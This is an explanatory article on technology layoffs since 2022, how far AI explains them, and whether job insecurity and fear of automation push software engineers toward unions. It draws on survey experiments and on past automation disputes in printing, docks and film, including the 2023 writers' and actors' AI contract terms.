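# AI layoffs and the unionisation of software engineers

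## Unions, software workers and the layoffs since 2022

A trade union is an organisation of workers that deals with an employer on their behalf, mainly through collective bargaining. This means negotiating pay and conditions for a whole group of workers at once, and it usually produces a written contract that binds the employer for a few years. Software engineers have mostly worked without unions, negotiating their own salaries and changing jobs when they were unhappy. Since 2022, however, technology companies have laid off more than 800,000 people worldwide, and many of those companies now give artificial intelligence as a reason. Some organisers argue that the layoffs are changing engineers' minds about unions. Engineers who are worried about their jobs must still go through several steps to win a contract that protects them, and a campaign can fail at any step.

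### How a union gains the right to bargain

Recognition means that an employer accepts a union as the bargaining representative for a group of its workers. An employer can grant it voluntarily. If the employer refuses, workers in the United States can ask the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections, to hold a vote. If most voters choose the union, the employer has to negotiate with it.

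Workers vote within a bargaining unit, the defined group of jobs that the union would represent, and which jobs the unit includes can decide the result. Suppose most of a studio's 40 testers want a union, but most of its 160 engineers do not. The union could win with 21 votes in a unit of testers alone, but would probably lose in a unit of all 200 workers. If the testers win, the engineers still have no union contract.

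A majority union has won majority support and bargains for everybody in the unit, including people who voted against it. A minority union organises and campaigns without that support and has no right to bargain. The Alphabet Workers Union, which employees and contractors of Google's parent company founded in 2021, is a minority union. It can publicise complaints, circulate petitions and advise members who face dismissal, but the company is free to ignore it.

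### Who counts as a tech worker, and how many belong to a union

The narrowest definition of tech workers includes only the engineers who design and write software. Wider definitions add testers, technical support staff, and contractors who work at a technology company but are paid by an agency. The choice of definition changes the figures considerably, because union statistics and layoff statistics cover different groups of people.

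The main US union figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), are grouped by occupation. The group "computer and mathematical occupations" had 6.5 million employees in 2025. It includes developers, testers, support specialists and statisticians in any industry, but not the self-employed. A programmer employed by a hospital is therefore in the group, while a recruiter at Google is not. Layoff trackers classify workers by employer, so they would include the recruiter in tech layoffs but leave out the hospital programmer. They may also miss an agency contractor whose assignment ends.

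| US employees, 2025 | Union members (density) | Represented by a union (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Architecture and engineering occupations | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Education, training and library occupations | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| All private-sector employees | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| All employees | 10.0% | 11.2% |

The two columns come from two survey questions. Interviewers ask employees whether they belong to a union or similar association in their present job, then ask those who say no whether a union contract covers the job. Density is the share who answer yes to the first question, and coverage is the share who answer yes to either. Computer occupations have 239,000 members and 285,000 people represented, so about 46,000 work under a union contract without having joined.

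Union membership among programmers at private software companies is probably lower than 3.7%, because that figure covers the whole occupation, including government employees, and 32.9% of public-sector workers are union members. Membership is 1.3% in professional and technical services, which includes computer services, law and accountancy firms. Unionised programmers may also be an unusual group, judging by their pay. Full-time union members in computer occupations earned a median of $1,665 a week in 2025, compared with $2,045 for non-union workers, whereas union members earned more across the whole economy. The bureau warns that such comparisons do not control for employer, region or the exact job.

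The membership rate has also not risen since the layoffs began. In 2023, 3.8% of workers in computer occupations were union members and 4.7% were covered by a union contract, according to an earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics table. The slight fall since then means little, since only a quarter of the roughly 60,000 households surveyed are asked the union questions, and the 2025 average lacks October because of the federal government shutdown. Members of minority unions can still answer yes to the membership question, so it is hard to attribute the flat rate to engineers joining unions that have yet to win recognition.

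### The layoffs, year by year

Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, kept by the startup founder Roger Lee since 2020, is a widely quoted count of layoffs at technology companies around the world. The totals below are Lee's, as reported by other outlets. Those for 2022 and 2023 come from IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), those for 2024 and 2025 from NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026), and the total for 2026 so far from the Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026).

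| Year | Employees laid off | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 164,969 | 1,061 |
| 2023 | 262,682 | 1,186 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 |
| 2025 | 122,549 | 257 |
| 2026, to about September | 123,305 | 289 |

Lee revises these numbers as reports come in, and Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of Salesforce software, has a later figure of 165,269 for 2022. The total peaked in 2023, fell for two years, and rose again in 2026. Far fewer companies were involved in 2026, and the average cut was more than 425 people, up from about 155 in 2022.

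Other trackers give higher totals. By 23 October 2026, TrueUp, a technology jobs site, had counted 196,349 people affected. Gonzales (2026) points out in *Tech Layoffs 2026* that this total includes non-technical jobs and cuts that companies have announced but not carried out. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that technology companies announced 178,450 cuts from January to November 2026, up 16% on the same months of 2025, while announced cuts across all industries fell by 41%. This count covers only US-based employers but is higher than Lee's worldwide count, and its later cut-off explains only part of the difference. The totals are better for following one tracker over time than for comparing trackers.

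A few employers account for much of the total number of layoffs. Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, about 13% of its staff, and Amazon announced about 18,000 cuts in January 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Morris (2023) reported in *Tech layoffs in 2023 are already one-third of last year's number* that Google cut 12,000 jobs later that month. The Google cuts led to a petition among its staff. In 2025, Amazon reportedly planned up to 30,000 more cuts.

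The company figures for 2026 are less certain. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) reports 8,000 layoffs at Meta, while Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), a compilation of press reports, gives 9,700. Estimates for Oracle, where employees responded with a collective letter, range from 21,000 in Founder Reports to 30,000 in Salesforce Ben. IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) gives 25,254, citing a count by the website TradingPlatforms. Microsoft's total of 23,000 across 2025 and 2026 comes from Founder Reports alone and deserves caution.

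### How many of the cuts AI explains

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer names artificial intelligence as a reason, whether or not AI now does the work. Challenger has counted these across all industries in the United States since 2023. Its total is 214,218, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Of these, 142,393 came in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21% of all cuts announced in that period. Economists at Goldman Sachs made a similar count and reached 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The two totals only weakly confirm each other, since both depend on what companies chose to announce.

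Such counts can miss some of AI's effect on employment, because a company that stops hiring, or lets a team shrink as people leave, announces no layoff. Goldman separately used a statistical model to estimate the net effect, and put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June 2026.

Counts of AI layoffs can also include cuts in which AI replaced nobody. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes layoffs made to pay for AI investment or because AI had disrupted the company's market, and it accepts the press's attribution as well as the company's own. With definitions this loose, estimates of the AI share of technology layoffs vary widely. IEEE ComSoc put it at about 27% for the first ten months of 2025. TradingPlatforms, in its 2026 count, listed AI as a factor in 91,215 of 163,427 cuts, or 56%.

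The monthly figures are another reason for caution. Employers cited AI for 38,579 US job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, when consumer goods makers and insurers accounted for much of the rise. AI's capabilities did not fall and then recover over those months, so the swings seem to reflect a few large announcements and changes in what executives choose to say about job cuts.

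The timing is strong evidence against AI as the cause of the first wave. Meta made its 2022 cuts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November that year. Subtracting Challenger's figures for 2026 and for January to November 2025 from its running total of AI-attributed cuts leaves about 17,000 across all US industries for 2023, 2024 and December 2025 combined. Technology companies worldwide laid off more than 415,000 people in 2023 and 2024.

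Two other explanations fit those years better. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, which made borrowing more expensive and reduced the present value of profits expected years ahead. Startups and fast-growing software firms depend on both borrowing and distant profits. Companies had also hired very quickly during the pandemic. IEEE ComSoc reported in 2024 that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Netflix had cut nearly 45,500 jobs in their latest financial year after adding more than 358,500 since 2020. But Amazon accounts for 70% of the six companies' combined headcount, and most of its employees are not software workers, so these totals are only a rough guide to hiring and layoffs among engineers.

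The cost of data centres had become a stronger explanation for the layoffs by 2026, while overhiring explained them less well than before. Goldman estimates that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment this year, and cutting payroll is one way to fund it. TechSpot described Meta's 8,000 layoffs as a way to offset its AI spending, and reported that as many as 7,000 other employees might move to AI work. Oracle had more than $100 billion of debt when it made its cuts, according to a headline in Fortune's *Layoffs*. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that even where AI was not replacing the jobs, the money for them was going to AI. AI is in one sense the cause of such layoffs, even though no software has taken over the work.

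Executives may also prefer to attribute layoffs to AI because it makes them sound like strategic reorganisation. Investors have traditionally rewarded layoffs that looked like reorganisation and punished those that followed falling sales, according to Fortune (2025). The same article reported Goldman's finding that share prices had lately been falling after layoff announcements, so citing AI may not be helping.

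Some evidence still suggests that AI has a direct effect on jobs. Goldman found that industries using more AI had weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, and it saw losses in some technology jobs. Unemployment is higher among young tech workers than among tech workers as a whole. At large public technology companies, the share of staff aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025, according to data from the pay software company Pave in Fortune (2026). A collapse in junior hiring would produce that pattern with few layoffs, but either AI or higher interest rates could cause such a collapse. Larger cuts may still be ahead. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions.

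The evidence best supports the view that interest rates and overhiring explain most of the job cuts of 2022 and 2023, and that AI matters much more in 2026. AI leads to cuts through its effect on companies' budgets as well as by replacing workers, and no available count separates the two.

### Why the stated reason matters even when it is wrong

Employees rarely see the budget behind a layoff, so they plan around the company's explanation. An engineer who blames interest rates can wait for hiring to recover or look for another job. Those options look worse to an engineer who believes that AI has taken over the work, because other employers can buy the same software and good performance may not help. Amazon told its staff in 2025 that it would need fewer people in some existing jobs, and a few months later the plan to cut up to 30,000 was reported. Whatever drove that plan, staff who had heard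 the earlier statement had reason to connect the two.

What a union could offer also depends on why jobs are being cut. A union cannot bargain over the Federal Reserve's decisions, but it can ask for limits on how an employer uses AI. "AI is something we can negotiate," Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, said in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. If a company is cutting staff to pay for data centres, the complaint is that management has the money but has chosen to spend it elsewhere.

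Tim Newman of the campaign group TechEquity told Axios that high pay and perks had given tech workers an "illusion of protection", and that companies were now destroying it by using AI as a pretext for layoffs. Sean Fern, a software engineer and union member, described a surge of organising among people who had learned that "even a good performing engineer can sometimes lose their job overnight". Both men want tech workers to organise, and membership figures do not yet show the surge Fern described. The AI explanation could also discourage organising, because engineers who think their employer can easily do without them may doubt that a strike would hurt the company, or may decide that this is a bad time to draw attention to themselves.

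## How job insecurity and fear of automation affect interest in unions

Job insecurity could make workers either more or less likely to support a union. It gives them a reason to want protection, and a poor job market makes it harder to escape insecurity by changing employers. But a poor job market also makes losing a job worse, and people who organise unions sometimes lose theirs. Researchers have found some evidence of both effects, and both are small.

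### Exit, voice and the risk of retaliation

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Software engineers have long relied on exit, by changing jobs. If that becomes harder, more of the unhappy ones can be expected to turn to voice, which includes forming a union.

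Leaving for another job has probably become harder for technology workers. In 2026 Gallup found that former technology workers made up 13% of people who were unemployed because of a layoff, about double the industry's 6% share of people in work. Technology workers must be losing their jobs more often than others, taking longer to find new ones, or both.

Job insecurity could also discourage workers from organising, because they may fear retaliation. US law forbids employers to fire people for organising, but employers were accused of unfair labor practices in 41.5% of union elections in 2016 and 2017, according to research cited in *Labor Market Tightness and Union Activity* (Pezold, Jäger and Nüß, 2023). A reputation as a union supporter may also make it harder to get another job. For *Management Opposition, Strikes and Union Threat*, Nüß (2025) sent 13,000 fictitious applications to German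 employers and found that callback rates were 15% lower for union members.

Suppose an engineer earns $15,000 a month, would need six months to find another job, and faces a two-percentage-point higher risk of dismissal if they campaign for a union. The expected loss from campaigning is 2% of $90,000, or $1,800. If a weaker market doubles the search to a year, the expected loss doubles to $3,600. Everyone in the bargaining unit gets the benefits of a union, including those who took no risk, so even a modest expected loss can lead people to leave the organising to others.

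Pezold and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula. In simplified form, a worker votes for the union when:

(pay gain − union dues) × chance of keeping the job × chance that one vote decides the result + personal feelings about unions > extra risk of dismissal for supporting the union × income lost if dismissed

A weak job market increases the income an engineer would lose if dismissed for supporting a union. The formula does not include fear of automation, but that fear could affect both the benefit of a union and the risk of supporting one. Protection against layoffs would make a union worth more to engineers, and they would lose less if dismissed from a job that may soon disappear.

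Nüß's dissertation, *Essays on Management Opposition and Unionization*, found that hiring discrimination against union supporters weakened during the Covid-19 downturn. In a weak job market, union supporters may therefore face less discrimination when they apply for jobs, even though being unemployed would harm them more.

### An experiment on fear of automation

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, tested directly whether fear of automation makes people more interested in unions. They surveyed 4,284 US workers and job seekers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. On average, respondents estimated a 35% chance that automation, robots or AI would cost them their job, or stop them finding one, within ten years. Computer and mathematical workers ranked sixth of 22 occupational groups for this fear. Among the top tenth of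 earners, the average estimate was nearly 50% for those under 40 but below 30% for older workers.

People who feared automation more were also more likely to say that they would join a union. This correlation does not show that fear was the cause, because people who find it hard to adapt might both fear automation and want more protection. Golin and Rauh therefore tested the effect of fear by randomly varying the information respondents received. Half received none. The rest saw an average estimate of the automation risk in their own occupation, next to the estimate they had just given for themselves. Some were told that the figure came from expert economists, and others that it came from people in similar jobs. In both cases it was the average guess of workers in that occupation in a May 2020 survey. The figure did not need to be a forecast, because its purpose was to change how worried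 people were.

Respondents then gave the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would join a union or stay in one. Those who learned of a risk up to 50 points higher than their own guess gave answers 2.8 points higher than they otherwise would have. When the gap was 50 points or more, the increase was 9.3 points. Learning of a risk lower than their guess had no effect. The increase therefore came from people who had estimated a lower risk than others in their occupation did, and it did not differ much between demographic groups.

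Bad news raised support for higher taxes and a larger universal basic income, but it did not make people more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Frightened workers may therefore look to the government for protection as well as to a union. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) likewise found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

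The union result needs some caution because it was one of twenty outcomes, and an index that combined it with retraining and changing occupation did not change. Respondents also answered minutes after reading the information, and nobody checked whether they later joined a union. Fear of AI has since spread among office workers. In 2022 it was highest among the least educated, but *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 40% of white-collar workers were concerned about AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Engineers who already expect to lose their jobs to AI may react less to another warning.

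### An experiment on the job market

Labour market tightness is the number of vacancies per job seeker. To test its effect, Pezold and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 US private-sector workers between May and September 2023. Respondents estimated the chance that someone like them would find a new job within three months of a layoff. A randomly chosen group then saw a personalised estimate of that chance, which a statistical model had produced from government data on people of similar age, education, occupation, industry and region. After seeing it, people who had underestimated their chances by 10 percentage points raised their estimates by nearly 6.

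The table shows the effects of a 10-point rise in the perceived chance of finding a job, roughly the difference between the bottom and the top of a business cycle.

| What respondents said they would do | Change in stated chance |
|---|---|
| Vote for a union | +1.0 points |
| Make that vote public | +1.1 points |
| Help organise an election campaign | +1.0 points |
| Go on strike | +0.8 points |
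| Look for another job | +1.9 points |

The estimate for strikes is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The increase in union voting is also small compared with the average chance of voting for a union, about 52%, reported by respondents who saw no information. A better job market made people slightly more willing to support a union, but it increased their interest in leaving by nearly twice as much. If the effects also work in reverse, engineers who see jobs becoming scarcer will be slightly less willing to support a union. That would count against the idea that workers push for changes at work whenever leaving becomes harder.

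The survey also measured what people did. Respondents could bid for brochures about forming a union or dealing with employer retaliation, using part of what they might win in a $500 lottery. They could also write a message to their coworkers about unionising. Around two-thirds bid something for each brochure, and 34% wrote a message. Beliefs about the job market made no difference to the bids or to how many people wrote. These results are stronger evidence than the stated intentions, because bidding cost money and writing took time.

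The information only made unemployment seem less frightening; it did not change what respondents thought their employer would do to union supporters. Its effect on union support was more than twice as large among workers who expected strong opposition from management, which is consistent with the retaliation argument.

### Union activity over the business cycle

An experiment on individuals could miss effects that build up when a whole region's job market changes. Pezold and colleagues therefore used three methods to look for regional changes in the US job market that had nothing to do with unions.

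One study began with the national growth of each state's main industries, which raises demand for workers in some states more than in others. A one-percentage-point fall in unemployment was associated with 0.34 more union elections per million workers a year, compared with an average of 21.5, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Union membership did rise slightly.

Chinese imports also weakened some local job markets more than others. Union membership fell in the areas most exposed to them, but this result disappeared when the analysis gave larger areas more weight. Imports may have closed unionised factories, which would reduce membership whatever the remaining workers wanted.

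The last comparison used the age of each county's population to predict when retirements and small numbers of young people would make workers scarce. Scarcity increased the number of people voting in union elections, but only when the analysis gave larger counties more weight. It had no clear effect on union membership or strikes. Together, the results rule out a large, consistent effect in the United States, but not smaller effects on particular outcomes.

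Records of NLRB elections provide slightly clearer evidence. Baumann, Engelhardt and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the Relationship Between Labour Market Tightness, Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in labour market tightness increased the union's share of the vote by about 1.5% and its chance of winning certification by about 3%. Unions also did better when unemployment benefits lasted longer. Both findings fit the idea that workers take more risks when losing a job would hurt them less. The study covers only campaigns that reached a vote, so it cannot show how many campaigns never started.

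Older studies have mostly found that approval of unions tends to fall as unemployment rises, and that strikes are fewer and shorter when unemployment is high. Across OECD countries between 1960 and 2022, union density fell faster when unemployment was higher.

Public approval of unions in the United States fell during the 2008 recession, but it has not fallen in every downturn. The share of Americans who approve of unions dropped from 59% in August 2008 to 48% a year later, the lowest figure in a series that began in 1936, according to Gallup (2026). It then recovered with the economy and reached 71% in 2022. Approval did not fall in 2020, when the pandemic put millions of people out of work, and it was again 71% in August 2026 despite the technology layoffs.

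The growth of unions in the 1930s is poor evidence that mass unemployment creates unions by itself. Gallup recorded 72% approval of unions in 1936, when unemployment was still very high, and membership grew rapidly in the years that followed. But membership had shrunk during the worst of the Depression, from 1930 to 1933, and the growth came after the economy had begun to recover. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 had also made supporting a union less risky by giving private-sector workers a right to organise and bargain.

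### How the two effects combine

Golin and Rauh's experiment changed what people thought about their current jobs, while the experiment by Pezold and colleagues changed what people thought about finding another. A layoff attributed to AI can change both beliefs at once.

At a hypothetical company with 1,000 engineers, 450 would vote for a union. Management then announces that AI will take over part of the engineers' work. This is no surprise to 600 of them, mildly bad news for 300 and very bad news for 100. Golin and Rauh's estimates imply that the announcement adds about 8 votes among the 300 and 9 among the 100. Hiring also slows elsewhere, and all 1,000 engineers lower their estimated chance of finding another job within three months by 20 percentage points. The job market experiment's estimates imply that this removes about 21 votes. This leaves the union with around 446 supporters, slightly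 fewer than before.

If the announcement were very bad news for everyone, fear would add 93 votes. After the loss of 21, the union would have 522, enough for a majority. But this would require every engineer to have underestimated the risk by at least 50 points, and few are likely to have been that confident after four years of layoffs.

This arithmetic treats an intention to join a union as a vote, and it applies results for the general workforce to engineers. Reading a number on a screen is also much milder than watching half a team lose their jobs, so the real effects could be larger in both directions. Before a vote can be held in the United States, at least 30% of the bargaining unit must sign in support of an election. At this company that means 300 signatures, about two-thirds of the people who privately favour the union.

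### What polls show about unions and AI

Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, surveyed 1,901 verified tech professionals and found that 67% would join a union if their company offered one. AsylumWraith's 2024 post on the technology site Slashdot, *67% of American Tech Workers Interested In Joining a Union*, reports that the figure was 94% at Intuit but below half at Apple, Tesla and Google. A chart on the data site Voronoi shows that the survey covered 34 companies, or an average of only 56 people at each.

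People who use Blind may differ from their colleagues, and the question left out most of what makes organising difficult. Employers rarely offer their staff a union, so workers usually have to campaign for one, often against management opposition. The question was also about unions in general, so the survey cannot show how much of the interest comes from AI or layoffs.

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, published a poll on AI in May 2026 that it had carried out with David Binder Research. More than 90% of working people favoured job and privacy protections from AI, according to the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*. Among those in work, 94% said workers should know if AI is monitoring them, and only 7% said their employer had told them how or when it does. The survey tested the federation's own policy proposals, and the exact wording and method are in a separate memo, not in the press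 release. People tend to agree with proposals described as protections, especially when the question mentions no drawbacks.

The release also says that people "overwhelmingly" trust unions over either political party to deliver these protections. Unions had the best rating of any institution, with 26 points more trust than distrust. But *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, an article on the pro-union news site People's World, reports that less than a majority of voters trusted unions for accurate information about AI. The poll is good evidence that workers want rules on AI, but it gives little indication of how many would join a union to get them.

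Polls by independent organisations also show that far more people approve of unions than belong to one. In August 2026, Gallup asked 1,200 adults whether they approved or disapproved of labor unions. Approval was 75% among college graduates and 73% in households earning $100,000 or more, so high pay and education do not seem to make people hostile to unions. Only 9% of respondents were union members.

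Many workers are also undecided. Ahlquist, Grumbach and Kochan (2024), in *The rise of the ‘union curious’*, compared a 2022 survey of about 2,500 frontline workers in low-wage industries with earlier surveys. Outright opposition to unions had fallen sharply, while more people were unsure how they would vote. Workers who reported four different problems at work were twice as likely to vote for a union as those who reported none. Layoffs may be another such problem, but the survey did not include software companies.

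Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* reports more direct testimony that insecurity has brought Google employees together in the Alphabet Workers Union. Members' accounts are good evidence of why they joined, but they don't show how many equally worried colleagues chose not to.

### How coworkers influence one another

Almost half of non-union private-sector workers in the United States say they would vote for a union, according to *Workplace Networks and the Dynamics of Worker Organizing* (Shepherd et al.), yet only 5.9% of private-sector employees belong to one. Employer opposition and weak labour law explain part of the gap. Workers also have trouble coordinating, because supporting a union is safer and more useful when others do the same. Five hundred engineers who each privately want a union may do nothing if each believes the others don't want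 one. The economist Suresh Naidu describes a union as something that turns the ties between coworkers into an organisation able to act together.

News of successful campaigns can change such beliefs. *Winning is Contagious* (Derenoncourt, Dube and colleagues, 2026) uses US union elections from 1961 to 2025 to compare places where a union narrowly won with places where it narrowly lost. These places are otherwise similar, so later differences probably result from the win itself. Narrow wins led to more wins in the same industry and state.

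In the study's experiment with 9,000 low-wage workers, those who read about recent union wins became more supportive of unions and thought that more of their coworkers supported them too. The effect was strongest among people who had little information and initially expected little support around them. Information about labour market tightness had little effect, which agrees with the job market experiment. Software engineers earn far more than these workers and have seen fewer union wins in their own industry, so a victory at a well-known software company might be unusually informative to them, though no one has yet tested this.

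Pezold and colleagues similarly found that better job prospects increased union support more among workers who thought many of their colleagues were also in favour. An employer can punish a few known supporters much more easily than most of a department.

Leaders can help workers coordinate. In *Leaders in Social Movements*, Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned union leaders to groups of workers in Myanmar. The leaders brought the groups closer to agreement on the union's preferred minimum wage policy, and in a separate experiment they persuaded more workers to take part in collective action. Layoffs could therefore damage a union campaign if they remove the few people others trust to lead it.

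AI could also divide engineers by making some more valuable and others easier to replace. Biasi, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Wage Inequality Affect the Labor Movement?*, asked nearly 200 union organisers about hypothetical companies in labour markets with the same average wage but different levels of inequality. The organisers expected much less support for a union in the unequal markets, which resembled the result of a new technology that raises some workers' market pay and lowers that of others.

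The same study tested workers' own reactions during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Of the writers who had seen a report on pay inequality in their industry, 23% doubted that the union's demands met every member's needs, compared with 9% of those who had not seen it. Nearly all of the increase came from writers with more screen credits, who probably had more to gain by negotiating alone. Senior engineers with scarce AI skills may be in a similar position.

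Organisers facing an unequal market were also 14.8 points more likely to seek small bargaining units of similar workers instead of one unit for the whole company. At a software company, this might mean leaving out the best-paid AI specialists. The remaining engineers would find it easier to agree and perhaps to win a vote, but they would have to bargain without the colleagues whose departure would hurt the company most.

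## What fear of automation did in printing, docks and film

Experiments can test whether fear of automation makes people say they would join a union, but they end too soon to show whether those people would win a contract. Printers, dockers, screenwriters and actors have all faced technology that could do part of their work, and some of their disputes over it lasted for decades. The outcomes depended heavily on whether the workers already had a union and whether their employers could operate without them.

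### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke machines and sent threatening letters in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. They had no legal way to bargain, because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made it a crime for workers to act together for higher pay. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot".

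In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that would replace them. But Nottinghamshire's knitters had worked on frames for generations, and mainly objected to low pay and to the shoddy stockings some employers sold.

Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a time. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The knitters also formed a society that asked Parliament to regulate their trade. The House of Commons passed a bill, but the House of Lords rejected it, and the society had collapsed by 1814.

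### Printers and dockers who accepted machines in return for jobs

New York's newspaper printers were in a much stronger position when automation reached them. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, dated from the 1850s and had already made sure that its members would operate the Linotype, the machine that replaced setting type by hand. A newspaper loses most of its value within a day, so printers could do serious damage by stopping work for one night.

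In December 1962 New York's newspaper printers went on strike over pay and over punched paper tape, which could run typesetting machines automatically. The strike shut the city's major daily newspapers for 114 days. The printers won a raise, a shorter working week and limits on the use of tape. But only three of the seven major dailies were left by 1967. The strike was not the only cause, as television and the growth of the suburbs were also taking readers and advertisers.

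By 1974, computers and photographic typesetting could eliminate the printers' craft. Local 6 of the printers' union signed an 11-year contract that let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate freely in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 printers. The *Times* produced its last Linotype edition in July 1978, while the job guarantees were still in force. The guarantees covered only existing printers, and the papers had no reason to train successors. The national union merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1987. The guarantees also depended on the employer's survival. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the bankrupt *Daily News* to reject its contract with the remaining typographers.

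Dockers on the US West Coast had made a similar bargain in 1960. Since the 1930s their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had largely controlled who worked on each ship, and its work rules limited how employers used machinery. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, employers could bring in machines and drop many of those rules. In return, they promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of the changes, and paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income. Casual workers did not have the same protection.

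Shipping containers then reduced the need for labour far more than the dockers had expected. They struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over who would pack and unpack the containers. The workforce shrank, but the union still bargains for the whole coast.

In both cases employers paid for the right to use the machines because existing contracts and work rules restricted their use, and the unions could enforce those rules by stopping work.

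### The defeat at Wapping

Britain's print unions had comparable power over national newspapers in London, and lost it within about a year. Rupert Murdoch's News International secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, where journalists could type their articles straight into a computer. The company wanted a contract that banned strikes and gave unions no control over staffing. When about 5,500 print workers went on strike in January 1986, it dismissed them and moved its four national newspapers to Wapping.

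The strike failed because the newspapers kept coming out. The electricians' union had helped recruit a replacement workforce, most of the journalists crossed the picket line, and lorries delivered papers that had gone by rail. The law helped the company too. Employers could dismiss strikers if they dismissed all of them, and recent legislation had restricted picketing and sympathy action. A court seized the assets of SOGAT, the larger print union, after the union told members elsewhere not to handle the papers.

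The unions called off the dispute in February 1987, and the dismissed workers received compensation but did not get their jobs back. Other national newspapers soon left Fleet Street and adopted similar technology. The print workers had been as well organised as those in New York, and probably just as afraid of automation. But Murdoch no longer needed their consent, because he had set up a way to publish without them before the strike began.

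### The East Coast dockers' automation clause

Dockers on the US East and Gulf coasts belong to another union, the International Longshoremen's Association. About 45,000 of them struck for three days in October 2024, closing ports from Maine to Texas. They went back to work after employers offered a 62% raise over six years, and the two sides left automation for further talks.

The dockworkers' union had demanded a ban on both full and partial automation. The contract its members ratified in February 2025 keeps the ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes only with agreed staffing, which includes new union jobs alongside the machines. These terms last until September 2030. The union won them by threatening another strike, which was enough because ships that cannot unload in New York or Savannah have few other ports to use. The union had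 less to gain than the New York printers from giving up control for money, since its existing terms already kept out the technology it feared most.

### The writers' strike and its AI terms

Film and television writers already had a union dating from the 1930s and one contract covering all the major studios when generative AI arrived. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) demanded that only people write scripts and that AI not produce the material scripts are based on. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about the technology instead, according to the National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023). The writers were on strike for 148 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) dates the written terms of the deal to 25 September.

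Those terms went far beyond annual meetings. AI cannot count as a writer, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the union's eastern branch, WGAE. A studio that gives someone an AI-written screenplay must treat that person as the screenplay's first writer, so it cannot pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. It must also tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to. The two sides did not settle whether scripts may be used to train AI, and the union kept its right to challenge that use.

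The rules reduce the financial reward for replacing a writer's first draft with a machine's. Unlike the lifetime contracts of 1974, they do not guarantee anyone a job. A studio that makes fewer programmes can still hire fewer writers, and the WGA's summary of its 2026 contract refers to an industry contraction that has reduced the number of jobs.

Writers kept all of these protections when they renegotiated in 2026. Studios must now also notify the union when they license scripts to train commercial AI systems, and discuss the licence if asked, but they did not promise to pay writers for it. AI had helped prolong the 2023 strike, but the union's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in extra contributions. WGAE's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that negotiators accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three to get that money.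 The WGA (2026) announced that 90.38% of voters had approved the contract, which runs until May 2030.

### What actors won, and what they could not ban

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over the possibility that a studio could scan an actor once and use the copy repeatedly. The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards* says that studios wanted to pay background performers for half a day and then use their scans for any purpose. The studios disputed that description of their offer.

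The 2023 contract distinguishes digital replicas, which copy an identifiable actor, from synthetic performers, which look like real people but nobody in particular. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) lists fairly strong terms for replicas. An actor receives 48 hours' notice before a scan and must consent to it. When a replica performs new scenes in the same film, the producer generally owes the actor pay for the days those scenes would have taken in person.

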